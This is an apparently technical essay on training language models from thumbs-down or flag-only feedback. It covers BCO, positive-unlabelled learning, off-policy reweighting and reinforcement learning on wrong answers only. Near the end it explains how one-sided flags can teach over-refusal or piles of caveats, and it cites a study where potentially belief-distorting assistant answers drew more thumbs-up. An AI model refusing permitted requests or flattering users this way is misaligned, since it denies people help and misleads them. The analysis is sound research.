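For a writing prompt, the classifier's odds of a like are 80 to 200, or 0.4, and multiplying by 1,000/100 gives the weight of 4. Before weighting, a rule that calls all writing good and all code bad correctly labels 80% of the likes and 80% of the dislikes. After weighting, it still correctly labels 80% of the likes but only 20% of the dislikes, an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing. To do better, the model has to learn how good and bad answers to similar prompts differ.

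The correction makes the 800 complaints about code count for only 200, even though code is where the assistant most needs to improve. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted dislikes provide about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. If users had liked no coding answers at all, every coding complaint would have a weight of zero. With flag-only feedback, there are no liked prompts, so the ratio is undefined.

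Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still includes the correction and recommends it when the prompts for liked and disliked answers differ a lot. The developer supplies a separate model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers for the classifier. The correction can remove only differences that show up in the prompts. If experts and beginners ask similar questions but rate the answers differently, a classifier that uses only the prompt can't tell the two groups apart.

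### What the BCO experiments tested

The first version of the BCO paper included experiments with mismatched prompts. The version published in 2025 leaves out those experiments and the correction, so its results cover only the loss and the reward shift.

Jung and colleagues first split ordinary preference pairs into likes and dislikes and trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases. Without the reward shift, BCO's performance dropped to about KTO's level, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model.

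The BCO paper then used HelpSteer2, a dataset of mostly real user prompts, each with two answers that annotators had rated for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The paper counted the top rating as a like and anything lower as a dislike. With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones. One possible reason BCO beat DPO is that it can treat both answers to a prompt as bad, which DPO can't.

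This dataset hardly tests the writing-and-coding problem. It has 14,442 answers to 7,221 prompts, and 38.65% of the answers are likes. The researchers removed ties, so no prompt has two liked answers. About 77% of the prompts therefore have one like and one dislike, and the rest have two dislikes, so the topic can be only a weak predictor of the label.

The comparison with KTO is also uncertain. Jung and colleagues report setting λ_U, KTO's weight on disliked answers, to 1.58 to offset the shortage of likes. That would make the imbalance worse, giving the dislikes 2.5 times the total influence of the likes. They may have meant λ_D, the weight on liked answers.

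BCO's gains on general benchmarks were modest. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard from 26.9 to 31.4, compared with 29.5 for DPO and 27.8 for KTO. The margins of error were about 2 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 47.7 to 50.6 on Arena-Hard but fell from 31.4 to 30.5 on AlpacaEval. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they had no benchmark built from real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

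### Treating silence as missing data

A developer with flag-only feedback has no likes to match prompts against, but may have many answers that nobody flagged. Statisticians have methods for a similar problem, learning from positive and unlabelled data. "Positive" here means the labelled class, so flagged answers count as positive even though they are bad. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives a medical example in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results. Similarly, an app that stores only complaints has no record of the answers its users judged acceptable.

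The methods depend on the chance that a bad answer receives a flag, which *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, calls the propensity score. The simplest assumption is that this chance is a constant, *c*. If users also never flag good answers, then

$$P(\mathrm{flag}\,|\,x)=c\cdot P(\mathrm{bad}\,|\,x)$$

where *x* now stands for the prompt and answer together. The developer trains a classifier on the whole log to predict which answers draw flags, then divides its predictions by *c*. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, users flagged 1% of answers and 5% of bad ones, so the estimated share of bad answers is 1%/5%, or 20%, which is correct. If coding answers drew flags 1.5% of the time and writing answers 0.5%, the estimates would be 30% and 10%. Even a developer who doesn't know *c* can see that coding answers are three times as likely to be bad.

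A developer can use the same idea to train a classifier of good and bad answers directly. If *c* is 5%, each flag stands for 20 bad answers, 19 of them unflagged. The developer therefore counts each flagged answer as 20 bad ones and subtracts 19 from the total weight of the answers counted as good. With 100 flagged and 9,900 unflagged answers, this gives 2,000 bad answers and 9,900 − 1,900 = 8,000 good ones, which are the true numbers.

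### When some people or harms draw more flags

These estimates go wrong when the chance of a flag varies. Suppose experts and beginners each receive 5,000 answers. Experts ask clearer questions and get fewer bad answers, but they notice and flag a larger share of them.

| | Experts | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of bad answers flagged | 10% | 2% |
| Flags | 50 | 30 |
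| Estimated bad answers, with *c* = 4% | 1,250 | 750 |

The correct average is 4%, since users flagged 80 of the 2,000 bad answers. The estimated total is therefore right, but the estimates for the two groups are in the wrong order. A developer who relied on them would work on the experts' answers first, although beginners received three times as many bad answers.

Harms that are hard to notice cause the same error. Suppose 100 answers are rude and 1,000 contain an invented citation, and users flag 20% of the rude answers but only 1% of those with invented citations. The log then has 20 flags for rudeness and 10 for citations, so rudeness appears twice as common when it is a tenth as common. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labelled examples are often the ones that are easiest to obtain or most obvious. A developer who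 knows how likely users are to flag each kind of answer can correct the error by counting each rudeness flag as 5 bad answers and each citation flag as 100.

Some harms may even attract praise. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or script personal decisions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. If the chance that users flag a harm is close to zero, dividing the number of flags by that chance does not recover the missing complaints, because there are almost no flags to count.

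The rated conversations also showed an apparent rise in potentially harmful interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the rise, but one possibility they raise is that the kinds of users who give feedback had changed. A developer tracking a complaint rate over time faces the same ambiguity.

### Estimating the chance of a flag

A weaker assumption lets the chance of a flag vary, but only with things the developer can observe, such as the topic, the language or the user's past behavior. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) warns that modelling becomes impossible when the chance depends on relevant variables missing from the data. A user's expertise often affects what they flag but is missing from the data.

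Even with the right variables, a developer can't use a log alone to separate the share of bad answers from the chance of a flag, as the example of 10,000 answers shows. Methods that estimate both must therefore make further assumptions about how each varies. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) presents a method that estimates the two together and matched or beat leading alternatives on 20 datasets. But good benchmark results don't show whether the assumptions hold for a particular product.

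In their study of positive signals such as copying, Wang and colleagues apply this approach to reward models. The mathematics is the same for flags. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one estimator for whether the user liked the answer and another for whether the user would act on an opinion. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Use both estimators to calculate, for each answer without a signal, how likely it is that the user liked it and how likely it is that the user would have acted.
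2. Train both estimators on those probabilities as if they were labels.

Translated to flags, if a fraction *b* of answers of some kind are bad and users flag bad ones with probability *e*, the chance that an unflagged answer is bad is

$$P(\mathrm{bad}\,|\,\mathrm{no\ flag})=\frac{b\,(1-e)}{1-b\,e}$$

For the 10,000 answers, this gives the 19% found earlier. If users flagged 90% of the bad answers instead of 5%, the figure would be 2.4%, and silence would be good evidence of quality.

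On PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM's reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a reward model that treated every silence as a dislike and 75% for the best method that assumed a constant propensity. Removing either the correction for hidden likes or the correction for varying propensity lowered ImplicitRM's figure to between 65% and 68%. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, its safety score on HarmBench was 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the model that treated silence as dislike.

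The users in these experiments were simulated, however. Wang and colleagues started with complete labels and hid some using propensities they chose. When they varied the response rate, between 10% and 90% of liked answers produced a signal, whereas BlenderBot 3's users apparently flagged only about 6% of the bad messages. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased also assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct, which a developer can't check from the log.

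Similar methods have begun to appear in policy training. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user by treating that user's data as positive and other people's data as implicitly negative. Most of what other people write is not bad, so the paper uses theory from positive-unlabelled learning to avoid penalizing knowledge that all users need.

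### An early warning from logged decisions

Designers of search engines and advertising systems met a related problem before language models were common. Their logs record which advertisement the system showed and whether the user clicked, but not what the user would have done with a different one. To estimate how well a new policy π would have performed, they reweight the logged results by how much more often π would have made each choice than the old policy, π₀:

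$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i|x_i)}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for the logged choice *y_i*. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) explains that the estimate is correct on average if the log records the probability the old policy gave to each choice. But it can be very misleading on a particular log, especially when a training method searches for the policy with the highest estimate.

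Suppose the old policy answered one prompt ten times, choosing A or B with equal probability. A always earns −1 and B always earns −2, so A is better. By chance, the log contains A seven times and B three times.

| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −2 |
| Times logged | 7 | 3 |
| Weighted estimate | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Average weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Estimate divided by average weight | −1 | −2 |

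For a policy that always chooses A, each logged choice of A has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimate is 7 × 2 × (−1)/10 = −1.4. The estimate for B is −1.2, so the worse answer looks better only because it appears less often in the log. A fair coin would produce B three times or fewer in about one in six logs of this size. A policy that always chose a third answer, one that never appeared in the log, would have an estimate of zero, the highest of the three.

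When all rewards are negative, the estimate favors policies that avoid the logged choices, and when all are positive, it favors policies that repeat them. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. Adding a constant to every reward shouldn't change which policy is best, but it can change which policy the estimate favors.

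Their solution is to divide the estimate by the average weight, as in the last row of the table. This average should be close to 1, so a value far from 1 also suggests that the policy has overfitted. In one test, a model had to decide which of 22 labels applied to each document. With all rewards negative, the ordinary method produced a policy with an average weight of 0.000, so it avoided almost everything in the log. It got 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong on average, compared with 3.4 for the old policy and 11 for random guessing. Dividing by the average weight reduced the errors to 2.1, whether the rewards were positive or negative.

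### Choosing a baseline

Dividing by the average weight makes training harder because the estimate is no longer a simple average over examples, so it can't be optimized on small batches. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, avoid this by holding the average weight at a fixed value. This is equivalent to subtracting a constant, λ, from every loss and using the ordinary weighted estimate. Their method, BanditNet, trains a separate model for each of several values of λ and keeps the model with the best self-normalized estimate.

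BanditNet was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with a loss of 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The logging policy, which produced the log, was wrong 49% of the time. BanditNet's error rate was between 8.2% and 13%, depending on the amount of data. Values of λ from 0.8 to 1.0 worked well, but with λ = 0 the model did worse than the logging policy.

Training with λ = 0 failed because correct labels contribute nothing at that setting, so the model only learns to lower the probability of wrong ones. This was in effect negative-only training, even though about half of the labels in the log were correct. With λ = 0.9, a correct label has an adjusted loss of −0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training mostly raises the probability of correct labels and only slightly lowers that of wrong ones.

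When a log contains only flagged answers, every loss is 1 and no choice of baseline λ can help. Training makes every logged answer less likely if λ is below 1, imitates all of them if λ is above 1, and does nothing if λ is exactly 1. The self-normalized estimate is the same for every policy that gives the logged answers any probability, which is correct because the log contains no comparison between better and worse answers.

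Adding unflagged answers with a loss of 0 only provides a comparison between answers that draw flags and answers that don't. In the example above, a rude answer is 20 times as likely to draw a flag as one with an invented citation. A policy trained to minimize flags would learn to avoid rudeness far more than invented citations.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that self-normalization can still reward a policy for moving away from the logged data when the old policy could never have made some of the new policy's choices. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for subtracting a baseline instead.

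With language models, a few answers can also dominate the estimate, because an answer's weight is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable, the answer's weight is about 17,000, compared with about 0.00004 if each token becomes 5% less probable.

### The data that complaints leave out

Most of these corrections need information that a flag-only channel doesn't collect:

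| Correction | Data needed besides the flagged answers |
|---|---|
| BCO's reward shift | Liked answers |
| Matching the topics of likes and dislikes | Prompts from liked answers |
| Assuming a constant chance of a flag | Unflagged answers, plus the value of *c* to estimate how many are bad |
| Allowing the chance of a flag to vary | Unflagged answers and whatever affects users' willingness to flag |
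| Weighting logged answers | The probability of each answer under the model that wrote it |
| Self-normalization or a baseline | The same probabilities, plus answers with different rewards |

A developer can easily collect some of this by storing a random sample of all answers, along with the model version, settings and probabilities that produced them. Paid raters can then judge the sample. If they rate 100 of 500 answers as bad, the share of bad answers is 20%, give or take about 3.5 points. If users flag 1% of all answers and rarely flag good ones, a bad answer has a chance of between about 4.3% and 6.1% of being flagged. Repeating this for each topic or group of users would reveal differences like the one between experts and beginners.

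Random samples work less well for rare harms. A harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would probably not appear in a sample of 500, so the developer would need a classifier or a much larger sample to find it. Raters also have to recognize the harm, which may be difficult if the user was pleased with the answer.

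## Reinforcement learning from wrong answers only

In mathematics, a program can check every answer a model gives, which avoids most of the problems of voluntary feedback. Training on wrong answers alone has matched standard methods in this setting, at least for some models.

The general approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Training makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and the updated model then writes new solutions. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

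Researchers often report Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. To estimate it, they collect *n* attempts at a problem, count the number *c* that are right, and calculate

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, Pass@1 is 25% and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Pass@1 matters most to a user who reads a single answer. Pass@*k* at large *k* shows whether the model can still reach a right answer, which is useful when there is a way to identify that answer.

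### Splitting the reward in two

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of this training. They used 7,500 competition problems from a dataset called MATH and sampled eight attempts at each problem. One version of the model trained only on its right answers (positive sample reinforcement) and another only on its wrong ones (negative sample reinforcement). Neither had a KL penalty, because the researchers got better results without it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

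| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalizing wrong answers improved Pass@1 on MATH almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering Pass@256. Rewarding right answers also improved Pass@1 but lowered Pass@256 by almost 6 points. The model trained on penalties kept its predictions about as varied as the original model's throughout training, while the model trained on rewards soon concentrated on a few solutions. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each 3.3-point difference in its last column equals one problem.

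The last row is the researchers' own method, Weighted-REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1 and leaves the penalties unchanged. It matched the best Pass@1 score on MATH and kept nearly all of the variety.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. Penalties alone brought its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, and its Pass@64 to 98.0%, compared with 98.2%. Rewards alone did not improve on the original model. With thinking on, the original model scored 94.5%, so the training probably brought out an ability it already had.

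### Why penalties alone did not cause collapse

Wrong answers are much more informative when a checker labels every attempt. The chances of a right answer and a wrong one add up to one, so lowering the chance of a wrong answer raises the chance of a right one by the same amount. With unlimited fresh samples, penalizing only wrong answers would change the model in exactly the same direction as rewarding only right ones.

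With a handful of samples, the two differ. Suppose a model can give two right answers to a problem, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and that each answer has its own logit. By the softmax rule from the discussion of unlearning, one step of size 1 has these effects:

| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Change in logit when training rewards A | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
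| Change in logit when training rewards B | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Change in logit when training penalizes C | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average change from rewards alone | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |
| Average change from penalties alone | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |

The averages are identical, but rewarding A makes B less likely, even though B is also right. B doesn't appear in 43% of groups of eight attempts, and in those groups rewards can only make it less likely. Penalizing C makes both right answers more likely every time. This fits the experiment, where rewards reduced the variety of solutions and penalties preserved it.

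Fresh sampling also limits how strongly training can penalize any one mistake. In the unlearning example, one step of gradient ascent lowered the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01 by 0.99. If training can penalize an answer that unlikely only when the model produces it, it does so about once in a hundred attempts, and the average reduction from these penalties is about 0.01 per attempt. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for why penalties on a fixed dataset can drive logits down without limit while penalties on fresh samples don't.

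The checker also labels new outputs as the model changes. If some of the lost probability moves to gibberish, the model starts writing it, the checker marks it wrong, and the next update makes it less likely. A log of complaints, by contrast, has no labels for outputs that the old model never produced.

Penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model already produces some right ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 63% of its attempts at the MATH test problems before this training, so much of the probability taken from wrong answers could go to right ones. In a model that almost never solved a problem, most of that probability would go to other wrong answers.

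Zhu and colleagues report that performance still declined noticeably when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE did not have this problem, which suggests that a small amount of training on right answers is enough to prevent it.

### The same method on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where "polarity" means whether a sample is right or wrong. They used DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, for the version that trains on both right and wrong samples.

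| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had seen a great deal of mathematics | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | Learned to guess answers without working them out | Made no steady progress and produced garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model | Became worse | Became worse |

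Training with penalties alone worked only for the first model, which Zhu and colleagues had also used. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Tang and colleagues found that repeated penalties kept moving probability away from the model's preferred tokens until irrelevant ones became likely. The checker still marked the garbled answers wrong, but once many attempts are garbled, penalizing one shifts some of its probability to the others.

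An earlier study, *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), had obtained good results with the third model. Training with penalties alone left the model's score on AIME 2024 almost unchanged (55.3% before and 54.9% after), but raised its average on four tests unlike the training data from 59.8% to 64.7%, the same as training on both right and wrong answers. On these four tests, a smaller version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 46.1% after training with penalties alone and 44.9% after training on both.

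The size of the penalties may explain the disagreement. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's scores from all eight attempts at a problem before discarding the right ones, so the number of right answers still determined how strongly training penalized each wrong one. A wrong answer scored −2.65 when the other seven were right and −0.38 when only one was right. When all eight were wrong, they scored zero, so problems the model never solved had no effect. Tang and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives every wrong answer the same reward, so problems with eight failures contribute the most penalties. The two studies also used different training problems, and Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch of samples, so the later updates relied on slightly outdated samples.

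Giving wrong answers more weight than right ones works better than training on wrong answers alone. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Weighted-REINFORCE beat GRPO on all three models, by an average of 2 to 3 points across five benchmarks. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best setting gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026) explains both the benefit and the risk of this emphasis. It shows that because the scores in a GRPO group add up to zero, the update does not directly raise or lower the logit of an answer the model did not sample. If four of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1. Dividing the positive scores by ten changes the total from 0 to −3.6, and a step of size 1 then raises the logit of an unsampled answer with a probability of 0.05 by 0.18. That answer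 may be a right one that the model rarely produces, or it may be another mistake. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reducing the positive scores in this way improved Pass@*k* over GRPO but could make training unstable in its later stages, which the paper attributes to confident wrong answers displacing right ones.

Tang and colleagues found another source of instability. Developers usually generate samples with one program and train with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Training on wrong answers widened this gap, and giving them more weight widened it further. Samples meant to be on-policy therefore become less so as penalties accumulate.

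### Penalizing old mistakes

Many developers can't use fresh samples for every update, because checking an answer can take minutes or hours and some of the data may come from an earlier model. The earlier example shows what goes wrong with older samples if its wrong answers are split into two, C and D. When the developer recorded the log, the model gave C a probability of 0.59 and D a probability of 0.01. Training has since reduced C to 0.10, but D has risen to 0.50.

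| Answer | Share of the log | Probability now | Change in logit, penalties on the log | Change in logit, penalties on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| B (right) | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| C (wrong) | 0.59 | 0.10 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| D (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.50 | +0.29 | −0.20 |

Training on the logged answers keeps penalizing answer C, even though the model now rarely gives it. Answer D is also labeled wrong, but the log contains so few examples of it that its probability rises more than that of either right answer. Training on fresh samples corrects this immediately.

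A developer could multiply each logged answer's effect by its current probability divided by its old one, as in the reweighting of logged decisions described earlier. On average this would reproduce the last column, but each rare example of D would count 50 times, which makes training erratic. Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, caps this multiplier at 1 and applies it only to wrong answers. Mistakes gradually stop affecting training as the model stops making them, while right answers keep their full weight however improbable they have become.

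In the example, C's penalty shrinks to about a sixth of its size. With these tapered penalties alone, D would still rise, by 0.045 instead of 0.29. TOPR also trains on the logged right answers, which lowers D by 0.20, so D falls overall. The cap makes the penalties safer, but here the model also needs the right answers to correct its new mistake.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with 16 logged attempts at each of 7,473 school mathematics problems. Training with full-strength penalties for wrong answers improved the model at first, but by the end most of its solutions were degenerate. With TOPR, the model kept improving and did substantially better than when trained on right answers alone. Accuracy was highest when right answers had about 10–20% of the weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the examples.

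Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They don't adjust for how probabilities have changed. Instead they subtract a baseline, *V*, from every reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the log, and *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training imitates right answers and ignores wrong ones when *V* = 0, and it penalizes wrong answers and ignores right ones when *V* = 1.

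Arnal and colleagues prove that the outcome changes abruptly when the baseline *V* reaches the log's average reward, which here is the share of logged answers that are right. Below that point, training ends with a policy at least as good as the one that produced the log. At or above it, the policy typically ends up giving a single answer, and the guarantee of improvement no longer holds. Penalty-only training sets *V* to 1, which is above the average reward unless every logged answer is right. The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer independently, which isn't true of a language model, but they recommend a low baseline for language models too.

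At the threshold, right and wrong answers have equal total weight, so Arnal and colleagues' rule gives right answers more than half of the weight. Le Roux and colleagues, however, got their best results when right answers had a fifth of the weight or less. The taper probably explains the difference. It removes most of the penalty for mistakes the model has stopped making, so a developer who uses it can give wrong answers more weight than Arnal and colleagues' rule allows.

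*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding ordinary imitation of the logged data. Lowering the baseline is thus another anchor, like the imitation that made rejected actions useful in PMPO's robot experiment. The benefit in practice is uneven. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a model trained on outdated samples averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests with Arnal and colleagues' method and 46.4% with GRPO, but GRPO did better on three of the seven, including both years of AIME.

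### When every attempt fails

GRPO has a different difficulty with wrong answers, which is that it often learns nothing from them. It calculates each attempt's score, called its advantage, from the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt then has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so GRPO treats the advantages as zero. Using −1 as the reward for a wrong answer changes nothing, because every reward still equals the mean. Zhu and colleagues had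 to switch off this kind of normalization to train on wrong answers alone.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸:

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

Under GRPO, the model therefore learns least from the problems on which it most needs to improve. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also provide no training signal, but the model has less to learn from those problems. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each problem in two popular training sets, only 47% of the problems in one set and 27% in the other produced both right and wrong answers.

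This waste is easy to miss because the training software runs normally while the model stops improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to record, from the first step, the share of groups with identical rewards. *DRIFT* (2026) directs full-strength GRPO updates to problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, where at least 83% of groups should contain both right and wrong answers. That makes training more efficient, but it doesn't by itself help the model learn from the hardest problems.

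### Penalizing confident mistakes

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, get a training signal from groups in which every attempt is wrong by penalizing mistakes more when the model was confident in them. Even with 16 attempts per problem, about 45% of their groups were all wrong early in GRPO training of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 35% still were at the end.

They start from a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. In their model, this chance is the policy's probability for the answer divided by *D*, a number that reflects how hard the problem is. Training this classifier on labelled answers turns out to be the same as training the policy with a reward of 1 for a right answer and

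$$-\frac{\pi(y|x)}{D(x)-\pi(y|x)}$$

for a wrong one. A wrong answer that the model considered unlikely has a penalty close to zero, and the penalty grows with the model's confidence.

The method, called LENS, needs several adjustments to work on long solutions. The probability of a whole solution depends mostly on its length, so Feng and colleagues use an average probability per token. They can't estimate *D* when no attempt is right, so they set it to twice the highest of these averages in the group. They also divide each penalty by the number of attempts. Otherwise, in a group with one right answer and many heavily penalized wrong ones, a lightly penalized wrong answer could score above the group's average, and training would make it more probable.

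Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong. Two have an average token probability of 0.8 and six have 0.6, so *D* is 1.6.

| | Two confident attempts | Six less confident attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty before division | 0.8/(1.6 − 0.8) = 1 | 0.6/(1.6 − 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Reward | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Advantage after subtracting the mean | −0.0375 | +0.0125 |

The advantages are no longer zero, but they are much smaller than in a mixed group, and Feng and colleagues reduce them to a quarter because confidence is a weaker signal than correctness. GRPO subtracts the mean, so the six less confident attempts have positive advantages, and training makes them more probable even though they are also wrong. The method assumes that a model stuck on a confident mistake is better off trying almost anything else.

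The results support this on MATH, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.1% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LENS | 56.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO | 67.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LENS | 68.6% | 84.4% |

The gains were larger on the harder problems, as expected if they came from groups with only wrong answers, and training stayed stable for more than 1,000 steps. But the model was also learning from groups that contained right answers. The experiment shows that wrong answers can add to training that also includes right ones, but it doesn't show whether confidence could guide a model that never answers correctly.

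The choice of signal matters a great deal because the model learns from nothing else in an all-wrong group. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested a length penalty on wrong answers in training meant to shorten solutions. Every version with such a penalty eventually collapsed, even at a weight of only 0.01. One run without the penalty also collapsed, so the penalty was not the only cause.

### Supplying a right answer

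Other methods from 2026 find a right answer to add to an all-wrong group. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) lets the model try again with guidance when all its unaided attempts have failed. When guidance raises the chance of success, this uses computing power better than more unaided attempts would. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 unaided attempts have a 15% chance of including a right answer. If it succeeds 20% of the time with guidance, eight unaided and eight guided attempts have an 85% chance.

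*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) suggests sampling more attempts on problems with a success rate near zero. This needs no guidance, but the researchers did not test it because it required too much compute.

Adding correct answers from a larger model doesn't always help. Mu and colleagues took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model usually failed and replaced some of its wrong attempts with correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. The small model did no better than one that continued training without them. They suspect that the problems were too hard for the small model to learn from even when it saw a correct solution.

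*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) tries to keep the added solutions closer to what the model would write itself. When all eight attempts fail, the model makes eight more, some of which may start from part of a reference solution. Up to four correct new attempts replace failed ones, starting with those the model wrote from scratch. The full reference solution goes into the group only if none of the eight new attempts is acceptable.

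## Flattery and over-refusal from one-sided signals

A program that checks mathematics marks a refusal or an evasion as wrong. Users flag far fewer failures, so a model can avoid flags in ways nobody intended.

Suppose users of a health assistant flag three answers that each gave a wrong dose of a medicine. The developer wants the model to learn to give correct doses. But all three answers also stated a dose, were about medicine, and lacked a warning, so the flags fit at least four rules equally well. The table shows how each rule would rate three other answers to someone who asks for a dose.

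| Further answer | Give correct doses | Never give doses | Avoid medicine | Bury every answer in caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct dose, stated plainly | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| A one-line refusal to discuss medicine | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| A wrong dose in a page of warnings | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

Three hundred more flags on plainly stated wrong doses would leave the four rules tied. One thumbs-up for a plainly stated correct dose would break the tie, provided it came from someone able to check the dose. Two more flags could also break it, one on the refusal and one on the wrong dose hidden among warnings. But users can flag a refusal only after the model has started refusing, and only if the feedback form accepts such complaints. Google Play requires only a form for reporting offensive content, which does not cover refusals.

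### How refusals spread to harmless requests

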